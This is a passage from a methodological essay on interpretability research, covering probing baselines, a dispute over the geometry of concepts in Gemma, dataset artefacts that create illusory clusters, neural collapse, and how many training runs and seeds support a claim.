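Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that reads the activations and one that learns the task. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations R and the property T:

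I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the activations. The difference between them is the information the activations carry about the property. Any probe gives a lower bound on this information, so the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" replaces the control task with a control function as its baseline. The function removes some of the information in the activations. In the paper's experiments, it removed the context and left only the identity of the word. The "gain" is the information lost when the function is applied. For parts of speech, BERT showed a gain in only 5 of 11 languages. For the grammatical relations between words, it showed a gain in every language, but contained at most 12% more information than the control.

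However, mutual information can't show what training contributed. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's activations contain no more information about the property than the sentence itself. A random network that gives different activations to different inputs also keeps all the information. Training can only make the information easier to extract, so an experimenter who wants to know what training did still has reason to use a simple probe.

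*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring ease of extraction directly, by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe. Random labels need a complicated probe, so they take more bits to send. The paper reports that this method works without the tuning that selective probes need.

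*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its method uses a learned prompt to make the language model itself give the label. Accuracy on random tags was 74.5%, only 19.8 points lower than on real ones, so the method ranked worst in the study by selectivity, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The random tags in a control task depend on the word, which the activations encode, so control accuracy reflects the activations as well as the probe.

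### A dispute about the geometry of concepts

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported a simple structure in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. The model has one of these vectors for each of its 256,000 tokens and compares them with its final activations to compute how likely each token is to come next. The researchers used them to compute a vector for each of 593 noun categories in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

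They reasoned that making "animal" more likely shouldn't change the odds between mammals and birds. If so, the "animal" vector should be perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. The cosines they measured were close to 0. They also found that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope, a shape like a triangle or a tetrahedron.

Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same analysis on nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated things such as a toaster, a penguin and a cactus. They got the same perpendicular vectors and polytopes, and got them again when they paired real animal categories with random, untrained unembedding vectors. The vectors for joy and sadness, which they expected to point in opposite directions, were also perpendicular. They concluded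 that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do either, so they nearly always form these polytopes.

High dimension alone doesn't explain why the differences are perpendicular to the parent vectors. If the child vector c and the parent vector p are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −1/√2, or about −0.71, because subtracting p makes the difference point away from it. The cosine is 0 only if c · p equals p · p.

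Shared words are enough to make them equal. Suppose all the word vectors are perpendicular and have squared length L. The parent vector is the average of N words, and the child vector is the average of M of those same words. Then

c · p = M × (1/M) × (1/N) × L = L/N
p · p = N × (1/N) × (1/N) × L = L/N

so (c − p) · p = 0. The words can be anything, as long as the child's list is part of the parent's.

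The calculation requires the word vectors to be roughly perpendicular, which whitening helps achieve. To whiten a cloud of points, you subtract its average and rescale it so that it has the same spread in every direction. Park and colleagues whitened the unembedding vectors because their theory requires it, and they report that the cosines were not close to 0 when they subtracted the average without rescaling.

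Whitening is far more drastic when there are few points. If the experimenter whitens the example network's 64 units using only the 40 inputs, every pair of inputs will be equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/39. This erases any clusters, and any invented hierarchy of concepts will fit perfectly. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its vectors equally far apart, but random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are already close to perpendicular.

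### What survives of the original result

One of the original authors replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique. The author accepted that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. The author also objected that the critics had plotted joy and sadness without estimating a vector for joy, so the plot couldn't show how the two were related.

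For one new baseline, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which breaks the link between vectors and meaning but keeps each child category's word list inside its parent's. The differences were still perpendicular, which the paper now attributes to the shared words. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so a child's list was no longer wholly inside its parent's. The real vectors stayed close to perpendicular, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of about −0.2. They take this as evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

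The −0.2 is about what the calculation above predicts. Sampling 70% of the words leaves c · p at L/N on average but raises p · p to L/(0.7N). If the child has between a quarter and half of the parent's words, the expected cosine is between −0.16 and −0.24. Real categories need not show this shift because their words have something in common, so any 70% of them give nearly the same average. This control therefore shows that the words in a category resemble one another, but it is weaker evidence that perpendicular differences are a special way of encoding hierarchy.

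A simpler test in the same paper is more convincing. Park and colleagues fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words and measured how far the other 30% lie along it, on a scale where members of the category should score 1 and other words 0. The unseen members scored close to 1, but close to 0 after shuffling. Neither shared words nor high dimension can explain this, so most of the categories have a direction that unseen members share.

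The size of the polytopes may also be informative. One commenter suspected that a list of "random" words written by ChatGPT isn't very random, and repeated the test with words drawn from Gemma's vocabulary. These words still formed polytopes, but smaller ones than the animals did.

If the geometry does reflect meaning, it could still have a simple source. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) built artificial word vectors using only the fact that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often. The difference between a child word's vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector, much as in Gemma. This pattern did not appear when the parents were shuffled. On this account, the model learned the pattern in training, but from statistics about pairs of words, without a special mechanism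 for hierarchy.

The pattern may not extend to every kind of concept. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the original method handles only single-token concepts, which excludes cases such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. Gangloff applied the estimator to mathematical structures, using texts about each, and found that the differences were not perpendicular.

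He also compared his own concept vectors with a baseline that used only word counts from the same texts. The vectors scored 0.72 to 0.79 at distinguishing texts about a concept from other texts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The word counts scored 0.98. Related concepts had similar vectors, but this pattern disappeared once he removed what the word counts explained.

The vectors also didn't indicate which of two concepts includes the other, although the model did have this kind of information. A probe classified statements that an object belongs to a structure as true or false, even for structures it hadn't trained on, with a score of 0.98 in the larger model. The same probe scored at most 0.58 when given word counts. A poor match between a concept and one type of direction therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

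The example network needs a similar baseline. If the average colour of each photograph predicts "animal" as well as the 64 activations do, the experimenter has no evidence that the network represents anything more specific than colour.

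## Ruling out artefacts of a small dataset

If average colour predicts "animal" in the example network, the photographs are part of the reason. Perhaps most of the animals stood on grass. A unit that responds to green will then seem to respond to animals in all 5 runs, and the match will pass a permutation test because green and animals do occur together in these 40 photographs. The match will disappear when someone tests the network on photographs of animals indoors.

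### Forty inputs that count as ten

Small datasets often come from templates, such as a sentence with different names filled in or one photograph with different crops. Suppose the 40 inputs come from 8 templates with 5 variants each. Variants of one template give similar activations, so the fifth adds little to the first four. The effective number of inputs is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

where n is the number of inputs, m is the number of variants per template, and the correlation measures how alike the variants of a template are. With a correlation of 0.8, this gives 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 40/4.2, or about 10.

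The formula comes from the variance of an average. If 40 inputs are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/40. When the inputs are built from templates, each one has a covariance of 0.8σ² with each of the 4 other inputs from its template. This multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the average is as uncertain as one taken over about 10 independent inputs.

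Adding more variants of each template barely increases the effective number of inputs. Eight templates with 500 variants each would give the experimenter 4,000 inputs but an effective number of only 10, while forty templates with one variant each would give an effective number of 40.

The same factor applies to a unit's correlation with a concept if all variants of a template share a label. For a unit unrelated to the concept, the standard deviation of the correlation roughly doubles, from 0.16 to about 0.34. The unit then exceeds the usual threshold of 0.31 about 40% of the time instead of 5%. If the concept varies as much within templates as between them, the templates have little effect on the standard deviation.

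A permutation test has to shuffle whole templates, so with four "yes" templates and four "no" ones, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels. Swapping "yes" and "no" gives a correlation of the same size, so the smallest possible p is 2/70, or about 0.029. That is low enough to test one concept at the 0.05 level, but not to search through 10.

Templates also create clusters. Five near-copies from one template form a tight clump, and tests for separate clusters will detect the gap between two such clumps because the gap is real. Splitting the inputs randomly in half doesn't help, because both halves contain variants of the same templates and a probe could succeed by memorising them, as probes can in a control task. All variants of a template have to go on the same side of the split.

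### Labels that go along with something else

A nuisance property is one that the experimenter isn't interested in but that varies with the label, such as the brightness of a photograph or the length of a sentence. Suppose 20 of the inputs show animals and 20 don't, and that 16 of the animal photographs are dark but only 4 of the others. A unit that responds only to darkness will have a correlation with "animal" of

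(16 × 16 − 4 × 4) / (20 × 20) = 0.60

This passes even the Bonferroni threshold of 0.58 for all 640 correlations. More photographs from the same collection would only make it more significant.

With only 40 photographs, properties unrelated to the label can correlate with it by chance, even if the photographs were chosen at random. Of 20 such properties (contrast, object size, amount of sky and so on), about one will have a correlation stronger than 0.31.

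The best remedy is to balance the inputs, here with 10 dark and 10 bright photographs in each group. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can shuffle labels only among photographs of similar brightness. The darkness unit then scores 0.60 in every shuffle as well as in the real data, so the test correctly shows no effect. Both methods work only for properties that the experimenter has thought of and measured.

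### Too few examples in each class

With very few examples, any group of points looks like a cluster around its own average. Suppose the activations of 64 units are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the 40 inputs belong to 10 classes of 4. The typical distance from an input to the average of its own class is √(64 × (1 − 1/4)) ≈ 6.9, while the typical distance to the average of another class is √(64 × (1 + 1/4)) ≈ 8.9. Every class seems compact and separate, even though the activations are unrelated to the classes.

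The difference arises because each input contributes a quarter of its own class average and so pulls that average towards itself. A new input would be about 8.9 from both averages. With 100 inputs per class, the two distances would be 7.96 and 8.04, so the difference would almost disappear.

A measurement made on the same examples the network trained on can converge slowly to its value in the whole population. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) bounds the gap between the within-class spread on the training data and that in the population. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per class, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

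### Gaps between the inputs

Clusters can also appear because the experimenter left out some inputs. For example, if a dataset shows cars only from the front, from the side and from halfway between, activations that change smoothly with the angle will form three clusters. Every test on photographs from the same three angles will show the same gaps.

We can test this by adding photographs at 20 and 70 degrees to fill the gaps. If their activations fall between the clusters, the network represents a continuous angle, and the clusters appeared only because the dataset lacked photographs at those angles. If they join one cluster or another, the network sorts the angles into groups.

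The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes evidence that language models arrange the months in a circle, though researchers still dispute how to interpret such circles. An experimenter who tested only texts about January, May and September could easily see three equally spaced clusters and miss the circle.

### One neuron with three meanings

A large dataset can have the same problem if it all comes from one kind of source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to find out what single neurons (units) in the last layer of BERT respond to. They used 624,712 inputs from four collections:

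- 164,246 questions from the website Quora;
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset;
- 203,736 other passages from Wikipedia;
- 198,085 sentences from online novels.

For each neuron, the researchers took the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most and looked for something they had in common. Neuron 221's top sentences from Quora included several questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, its top sentences began with a date and described events such as an air battle. In the novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone who saw only one dataset would have had a convincing explanation of the neuron, but the explanation would have depended on the dataset.

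Two annotators judged each list of ten without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 units, and 14% of the lists of random sentences. The neurons were therefore no easier to interpret than random directions. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

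Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The four collections lie in different regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction in one collection therefore tend to be similar to each other, and in another collection the same direction leads to a different group of similar sentences.

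A few unusual sentences made this worse. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10%, so outliers were only part of the cause.

Some patterns held in all four collections. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five levels and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from one level to the next. In a single collection, chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. Between 23% and 30% of pairs showed one in a single collection, and 1.9% showed one in all four. If the collections were independent, chance would almost never produce a trend in all four. So BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning, but most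 of the trends found in any one collection didn't hold in all four.

Later researchers have tried to guard against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. The paper notes that this check may not help with a neuron that activates most strongly in only one kind of text.

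Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features from a sparse autoencoder on fresh inputs. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the feature and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. The failures don't seem to be due to poor texts. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83% of real examples.

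About 94% of the interpretable features therefore responded to more than half of the new texts, which is much better than the BERT result might suggest. But the test was also easier, because the new texts imitated the old examples instead of coming from a different source, and Tian and colleagues had already excluded about four fifths of the features they sampled, including rare ones.

A probe that works on a second dataset doesn't show that the same units are responsible in both. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that the probe can succeed because the information is spread over many neurons, even if the analysis picks out different ones in each dataset. It recommends measuring the overlap between the two sets directly. In the example network, two random sets of 5 units would share 5 × 5 / 64 ≈ 0.4 units on average, so an overlap of 3 would be strong evidence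 against chance.

### Why clusters of training inputs prove little

Experimenters often inspect a network on the same inputs it trained on. If a classifier trains for long enough, its training inputs may form one cluster per class, whatever the labels mean.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard networks can learn completely random labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without changing the training settings. These networks, like those Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels, did no better than guessing on new images. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), networks that use the usual methods for limiting overfitting still fit random labels very well in most cases.

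In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described how, when a classifier keeps training after it has stopped making errors on its training data, its last-layer activations for each class shrink towards a single point. They called this neural collapse. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports direct evidence of it on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. The experiments used networks of various widths, some with four fully connected layers and others with a standard architecture for images. Networks that were wide enough learned all the labels, and their activations collapsed into one tight cluster per arbitrary class.

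The paper's theory treats the last-layer activations as numbers that training can set freely, because a large enough network can map any input to any activations. Training then minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large activations and weights. Suppose two inputs have the same label but different activations. Moving both to their midpoint reduces the penalty and can't increase their average error, because the error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the activations. The best solution therefore has one point per class. If the classes are equally large, the points are equally far apart, so three classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, whatever the inputs are.

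If the example network is a three-way classifier and the 40 inputs come from its training set, the training objective favours three neat clusters whatever the three labels are. The clusters would be much neater than those of 20 untrained networks, and training would have produced them, but the network might only have memorised each input's label.

Testing on new inputs can reveal this. The 2021 study measured collapse only on training images. Random labels are unrelated to what the images show, so clusters of new images can match them only by chance. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that the weights of networks trained on random labels align with the principal components of the inputs, so new images could still form groups based on their appearance.

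Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared training and test images with the correct labels. They measured

average squared distance of inputs from their class mean / average squared distance of class means from the overall mean

which is 0 when every class has collapsed to a point. Over a range of datasets and networks, the ratio often came close to 0 on training images but stayed well above it on test images. When they reduced the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 50,000 to 12,500, the training clusters became tighter and the test clusters looser. This is bad news for small experiments, because the clusters look best when there is least data behind them. The researchers note that they compared the networks after finite training, and that with unlimited training they would expect the training clusters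 to collapse fully at every size.

They also trained a small network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer collapsed least. So in this preliminary test, the training inputs were most misleading in the layer just before the output, where researchers often look for clusters.

Collapse doesn't prove that a network has only memorised. Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* that a three-layer network can have both collapse and a test error close to zero if the classes are well separated. Easier tasks also give tighter clusters. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites ratios of about 0.0001 for handwritten digits and above 1 for a difficult set of photographs.

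Not every classifier collapses. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse on four datasets within a normal length of training, and the spread on training inputs was within a factor of ten of the spread on held-out inputs. A small network trained for 10,000 steps on a few hundred examples may be well past a normal length of training. Computing the ratio on both training and held-out inputs takes seconds and shows how much the two values differ.

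The inputs and the labels can both shape the clusters, at different times in training. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, which gave 20 partly arbitrary labels. Early in training the activations formed ten clusters, which reflected the images, and later they moved towards 20, which reflected the labels. The researchers also merged the ten classes into five. The activations collapsed into five clusters, but each contained two smaller ones, which the researchers used to recover the original classes with 93% accuracy on test images. One of the three types of network they tried showed no such subclusters. Clusters at a single checkpoint may therefore reflect the inputs, the labels or both.

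### Checking the inputs

The cheapest checks need no new data or training, so they come first:

1. Cluster the raw inputs. Run the same analysis on the pixels or word counts and compute the adjusted Rand index between those clusters and the ones in the activations. If it is high, the network may only have preserved groups that were already there.
2. Remove near-duplicates. Find each input's nearest neighbour among the raw inputs, look at the closest pairs and keep one from each family. If this leaves 8 inputs out of 40, the dataset is too small for a claim about clusters.
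3. Balance nuisance properties across the labels, or shuffle labels only among inputs that are similar in those properties.
4. Resample by template and see whether the pattern survives.
5. Draw a fresh set of inputs.
6. Draw a fresh training set and train again.

Resampling can reuse saved activations, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, so it takes very little extra compute. But when inputs are variants of shared templates, the experimenter has to resample templates rather than individual inputs. Suppose one of the three clusters consists of the 5 variants of a single template. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws 40 inputs with repeats allowed, misses all five variants only about 0.5% of the time, so the cluster looks stable. A bootstrap that draws 8 templates with repeats allowed misses that template, and therefore loses the cluster, 34% of the time.

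The bootstrap works better for correlations than for cluster scores, because repeated draws create exact copies, which look like tight clusters. For a score such as the silhouette, leaving out one or two templates at a time is safer. With 8 templates, the experimenter can try all 36 ways of doing this.

Resampling cannot add a kind of input that the dataset lacks. Fresh inputs should come from new templates and, if possible, a new source, since another 40 photographs from the same collection would probably have the same grass in them. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. A failure on one dataset may only narrow the claim. If unit 17 follows brightness in photographs but not in drawings, the experimenter can still report that it follows brightness in photographs.

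Training on a fresh dataset can show whether a result depends on quirks of the original examples. New seeds can't show this, because all 5 runs of the example network share the same training examples. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that a behaviour found in one model may be missing from another trained on slightly different data. If new data aren't available, the experimenter can divide the training examples in half, keeping all examples from the same template together, and train a network on each half. The experimenter should then compare the two networks with each other, not with the original, because a smaller training set can itself change how tight the clusters are.

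## Repeating the training run: what to vary and how many seeds

Runs can differ in more than their training set. Suppose all 5 runs of the example network, each with its own starting weights and data order, show the three clusters. Five runs support a weaker claim than most people expect, and are not enough to conclude that this way of training produces the clusters.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a trained network from the procedure that made it. Thousands of papers had studied BERT, but most used the same few sets of published weights, so it was unclear which findings came from BERT's design and which from those particular weights. The researchers trained 25 new copies with different starting weights and data orders. On most tasks the original scored within the range of the 25, but it did better than all of them at recognising duplicate questions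 and worse at answering questions about a passage. These exceptions may not be due to chance alone, because the researchers didn't reproduce the original training exactly.

### Why more inputs can't replace more runs

Suppose the example network's cluster score has a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs, and that the choice of 40 inputs adds another 0.05 (invented numbers). Every run uses the same inputs, so an unusual set of inputs shifts all the scores together. The uncertainty in the average score is roughly

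√(run SD² / number of runs + input SD²)

where SD is the standard deviation, and the input SD shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs.

| Runs | Inputs | Uncertainty in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.019 |

With one run, the uncertainty never falls below 0.04, however many inputs the experimenter collects, and with 40 inputs it never falls below 0.05, however many runs there are. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) ran into the second limit when comparing agents with and without memory on 64 test maps. Estimating the success rate of the agent without memory on new maps to within 5 percentage points would have required more maps, however many seeds were used.

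Sellam and colleagues' "Multi-Bootstrap" accounts for uncertainty from both the seeds and the test items. It resamples both with replacement, recomputes the average, and repeats this many times. With only 5 seeds, the estimated spread due to the seeds is about 11% too small, because the resampled averages vary around the mean of those five runs instead of the true mean.

Saving more checkpoints from a run doesn't add replicates. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats each seed's run as one replicate and its checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run. Four checkpoints from each of five runs therefore give five replicates, not 20.

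Some runs are only partly independent. Fine-tuning each of the 25 MultiBERTs five times gives 125 models with only 25 independent starting points. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) avoids this problem by using one fine-tuning seed per model. The formula for inputs that share a template also applies here. If models with the same starting point have a correlation of 0.5, the 125 models count as 125 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 42, independent models.

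### What can differ between runs

| Source | What it changes | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Where training begins | Save the weights at step 0 and load them in every run |
| Data order | Which examples the network sees together, and when | Save the shuffled list |
| Data sample | Which examples are in the training set | Use the same file |
| Hardware | The order in which a chip adds numbers, and so the rounding | Use one machine with deterministic settings, if it has them |
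| Analysis | Starting centres for k-means, the split between training and test inputs for a probe | Give the analysis its own seed |

Many programs draw all their random numbers from one seeded sequence. Adding a line that draws one extra number then changes every number drawn afterwards. Giving each source of randomness its own seed avoids this and lets the experimenter vary one source at a time.

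Fixing the seed alone doesn't guarantee the same result, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out. Graphics chips do many additions in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time. This changes the rounding slightly, and thousands of training steps can magnify the difference. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) gives this as one reason runs with identical seeds can differ. The paper also checked whether 8 runs of an image network were enough by training 80 more. The average accuracy was 57.3% in the 8 runs and 58.0% in the 80, with a standard deviation of 3 points in both sets. Extra runs make the average more precise without reducing the spread between networks. Here, the standard error of the average fell from about 1.1 points to 0.3.

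To test a claim about a training procedure, the experimenter should simultaneously vary everything the claim allows to vary. Varying one source at a time helps explain why runs differ, but the separate effects may not sum to the combined effect. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a language model with 300 million parameters five times for each of three options and measured its error (loss) on held-out text.

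| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

If the two sources acted independently and their variances added, varying both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105. The measured figure is lower, and either source alone produces most of it. Kim and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier evidence that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation between final models. On that account, training amplifies any early difference until the runs are about as far apart as they will get. But five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these figures can't show whether starting weights or data order matters more.

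For the example network, it would be more informative to train 3 sets of starting weights, each with the same 3 data orders. If the clusters depend on the starting weights, the three runs that share a set of starting weights will produce similar clusters, which will differ from those in the other six runs.

### The analysis has a seed too

The experimenter can rerun the analysis on saved activations with 20 different seeds, which takes almost no compute. Suppose one network's score has a standard deviation of 0.03 when only the analysis seed changes. If the standard deviation between training runs is 0.04, differences between the networks account for only √(0.04² − 0.03²) ≈ 0.026. Averaging each run's score over several analysis seeds removes most of the variation that the analysis adds.

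Sparse autoencoders show how much the choice of what to vary can matter, because researchers can train several on the same frozen language model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin also kept the autoencoder fixed and changed only the seed of the tests that score it. He found that scores from a standard set of tests were noisier than the field assumes.

Changing the autoencoder's own seed changes some of its features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that the overlap between seeds falls as the number of features grows, but rises with longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds, but they used smaller autoencoders of a different type.

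The features that recur across seeds seem to be the important ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that these stable features account for most of an autoencoder's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, though, they occupy a region of activation space that different seeds recover, so they aren't pure noise. Each seed divides that region up differently. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, changed the size of the autoencoder and found a similar pattern. About 70% of the feature directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features, and common features were more likely to persist than rare ones. A claim about one feature from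 one autoencoder therefore needs checking with other seeds, particularly if the feature is rarely active.

### How many runs show that a pattern is common

Suppose a pattern appears in a share p of all the runs that a procedure could produce. The probability that n runs out of n show it is pⁿ. With p = 0.55, five out of five would happen 0.55⁵ ≈ 5% of the time, and with any smaller p it would happen less often. Seeing the pattern in every run therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that p is above

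0.05^(1/n)

For five runs this is 55%. A similar calculation gives the limit when one run lacks the pattern.

| Number of runs | Lower limit if all show it | Lower limit if all but one show it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

These are lower limits, not best guesses, and we would also see five out of five if every run had the pattern. But an experimenter who writes "training reliably produces three clusters" probably means something like 95% of runs, and supporting that claim takes 59 out of 59 runs with the pattern. If the experimenter came up with the claim after looking at seeds 1 and 2, only the other three runs count as evidence, and the lower limit falls to 37%.

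*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) applies this arithmetic to fine-tuned models. To show with 90% confidence that a training recipe fails less than 10% of the time, a developer needs 22 runs without a failure, or 59 with at most two. Even a recipe that fails only 5% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting through 22 runs without a failure (0.95²² ≈ 0.32). A plan that gives this recipe an 80% chance of passing needs 128 runs, and the developer has to choose the number of runs before starting.

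Showing that training makes some difference takes far fewer runs. In a permutation test of 3 trained networks against 3 untrained ones, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores belong to the trained networks. The lowest possible one-sided p is therefore 1/20 = 0.05, which occurs when the trained networks have the three highest scores. With 4 against 4, the minimum is 1/70, or about 0.014, and with 5 against 5 it is 1/252, or about 0.004.

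The experimenter can lower this limit by adding untrained networks, which take little compute, so it matters mainly when both groups need training, such as when comparing networks trained with and without a penalty on large weights. A p of 0.004 is evidence against the idea that training has no effect on the score. It doesn't mean that 99.6% of runs have the clusters, and the five trained runs still support only the claim that more than 55% do.

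### Measuring the noise before measuring the effect

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) had already written down five conclusions when repeated runs invalidated them. They were fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek, and accuracy hardly improved. They blamed the training data, built five more datasets and interpreted the differences between them. Then they trained a model with about 35 billion parameters three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

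With 1,000 test questions, the usual margin of error was 3.4 points either way. That margin covers only the variation from the choice of questions, not the variation between training runs.

To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × SD / difference)²

runs, where SD is the standard deviation between runs. The three Greek scores have an SD of 4.4 points, so the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 runs per group, and one of 3.2 points about 40. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. For the example network, with an SD of 0.04 and a difference of 0.05, the answer is 14 per group.

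The SD is also uncertain. With three runs, the 95% interval for the Greek model's SD is 2.3 to 27.7 points. With five runs, the interval is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimated SD, and with ten it is 0.7 to 1.8 times. "How to Do Statistical Evaluations" suggests a pilot of about 10 seeds before choosing the final number. These intervals also assume that scores follow a bell curve, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos think two scores near 76 and one near 69 look more like an occasional failure than even scatter.

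The noise also has to be measured separately for each quantity. In the same three runs, the typical length of the model's reasoning varied only between 132 and 152 words, and nearly all of the reasoning was in Greek in each run.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Sellam and colleagues call a comparison paired when each run in one group shares its starting point with a run in the other. If the paired scores have a correlation of r, the number of runs per group is multiplied by 1 − r, so with r = 0.5 the example network would need 7 instead of 14. Pairing doesn't work across architectures of different sizes, because the same seed number then gives unrelated starting weights. In Kim and colleagues' results, runs with the same starting weights but different data orders varied almost as much as runs that shared neither. Pairing may therefore help little, and the experimenter should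 estimate r from a pilot before relying on it.

### When the runs fall into two groups

Suppose the five runs of the example network score 0.65, 0.64, 0.66, 0.45 and 0.46, while untrained networks average 0.50. Three runs formed clear clusters, and two formed none beyond what untrained networks have. The usual summary, a mean of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.11, would make it look as if training adds a little clustering, even though no run scored near 0.57.

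Even with a tiny network, the results of repeated training runs can fall into distinct groups. Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but training often gets stuck with three of the four cases right. In 100 training runs of such a network, some ended at 50% accuracy, some at 75% and some at 100%. Some grouping was inevitable because accuracy on four cases can take only five values, but the final weights formed groups too.

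Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same kind of split in larger networks. In one experiment they trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit the training examples equally well, one based on sentence structure and one based only on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a network that follows the structural rule scores 100% and one that follows word order scores 0%.

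Each setting was trained with 80 seeds. With three layers, most networks scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 56 of the 80 six-layer networks had scored 100% and the other 24 had scored 0%, their mean would also have been 70%, so the mean alone would not distinguish networks that had half-learned a rule from networks that had fully learned one of two rules.

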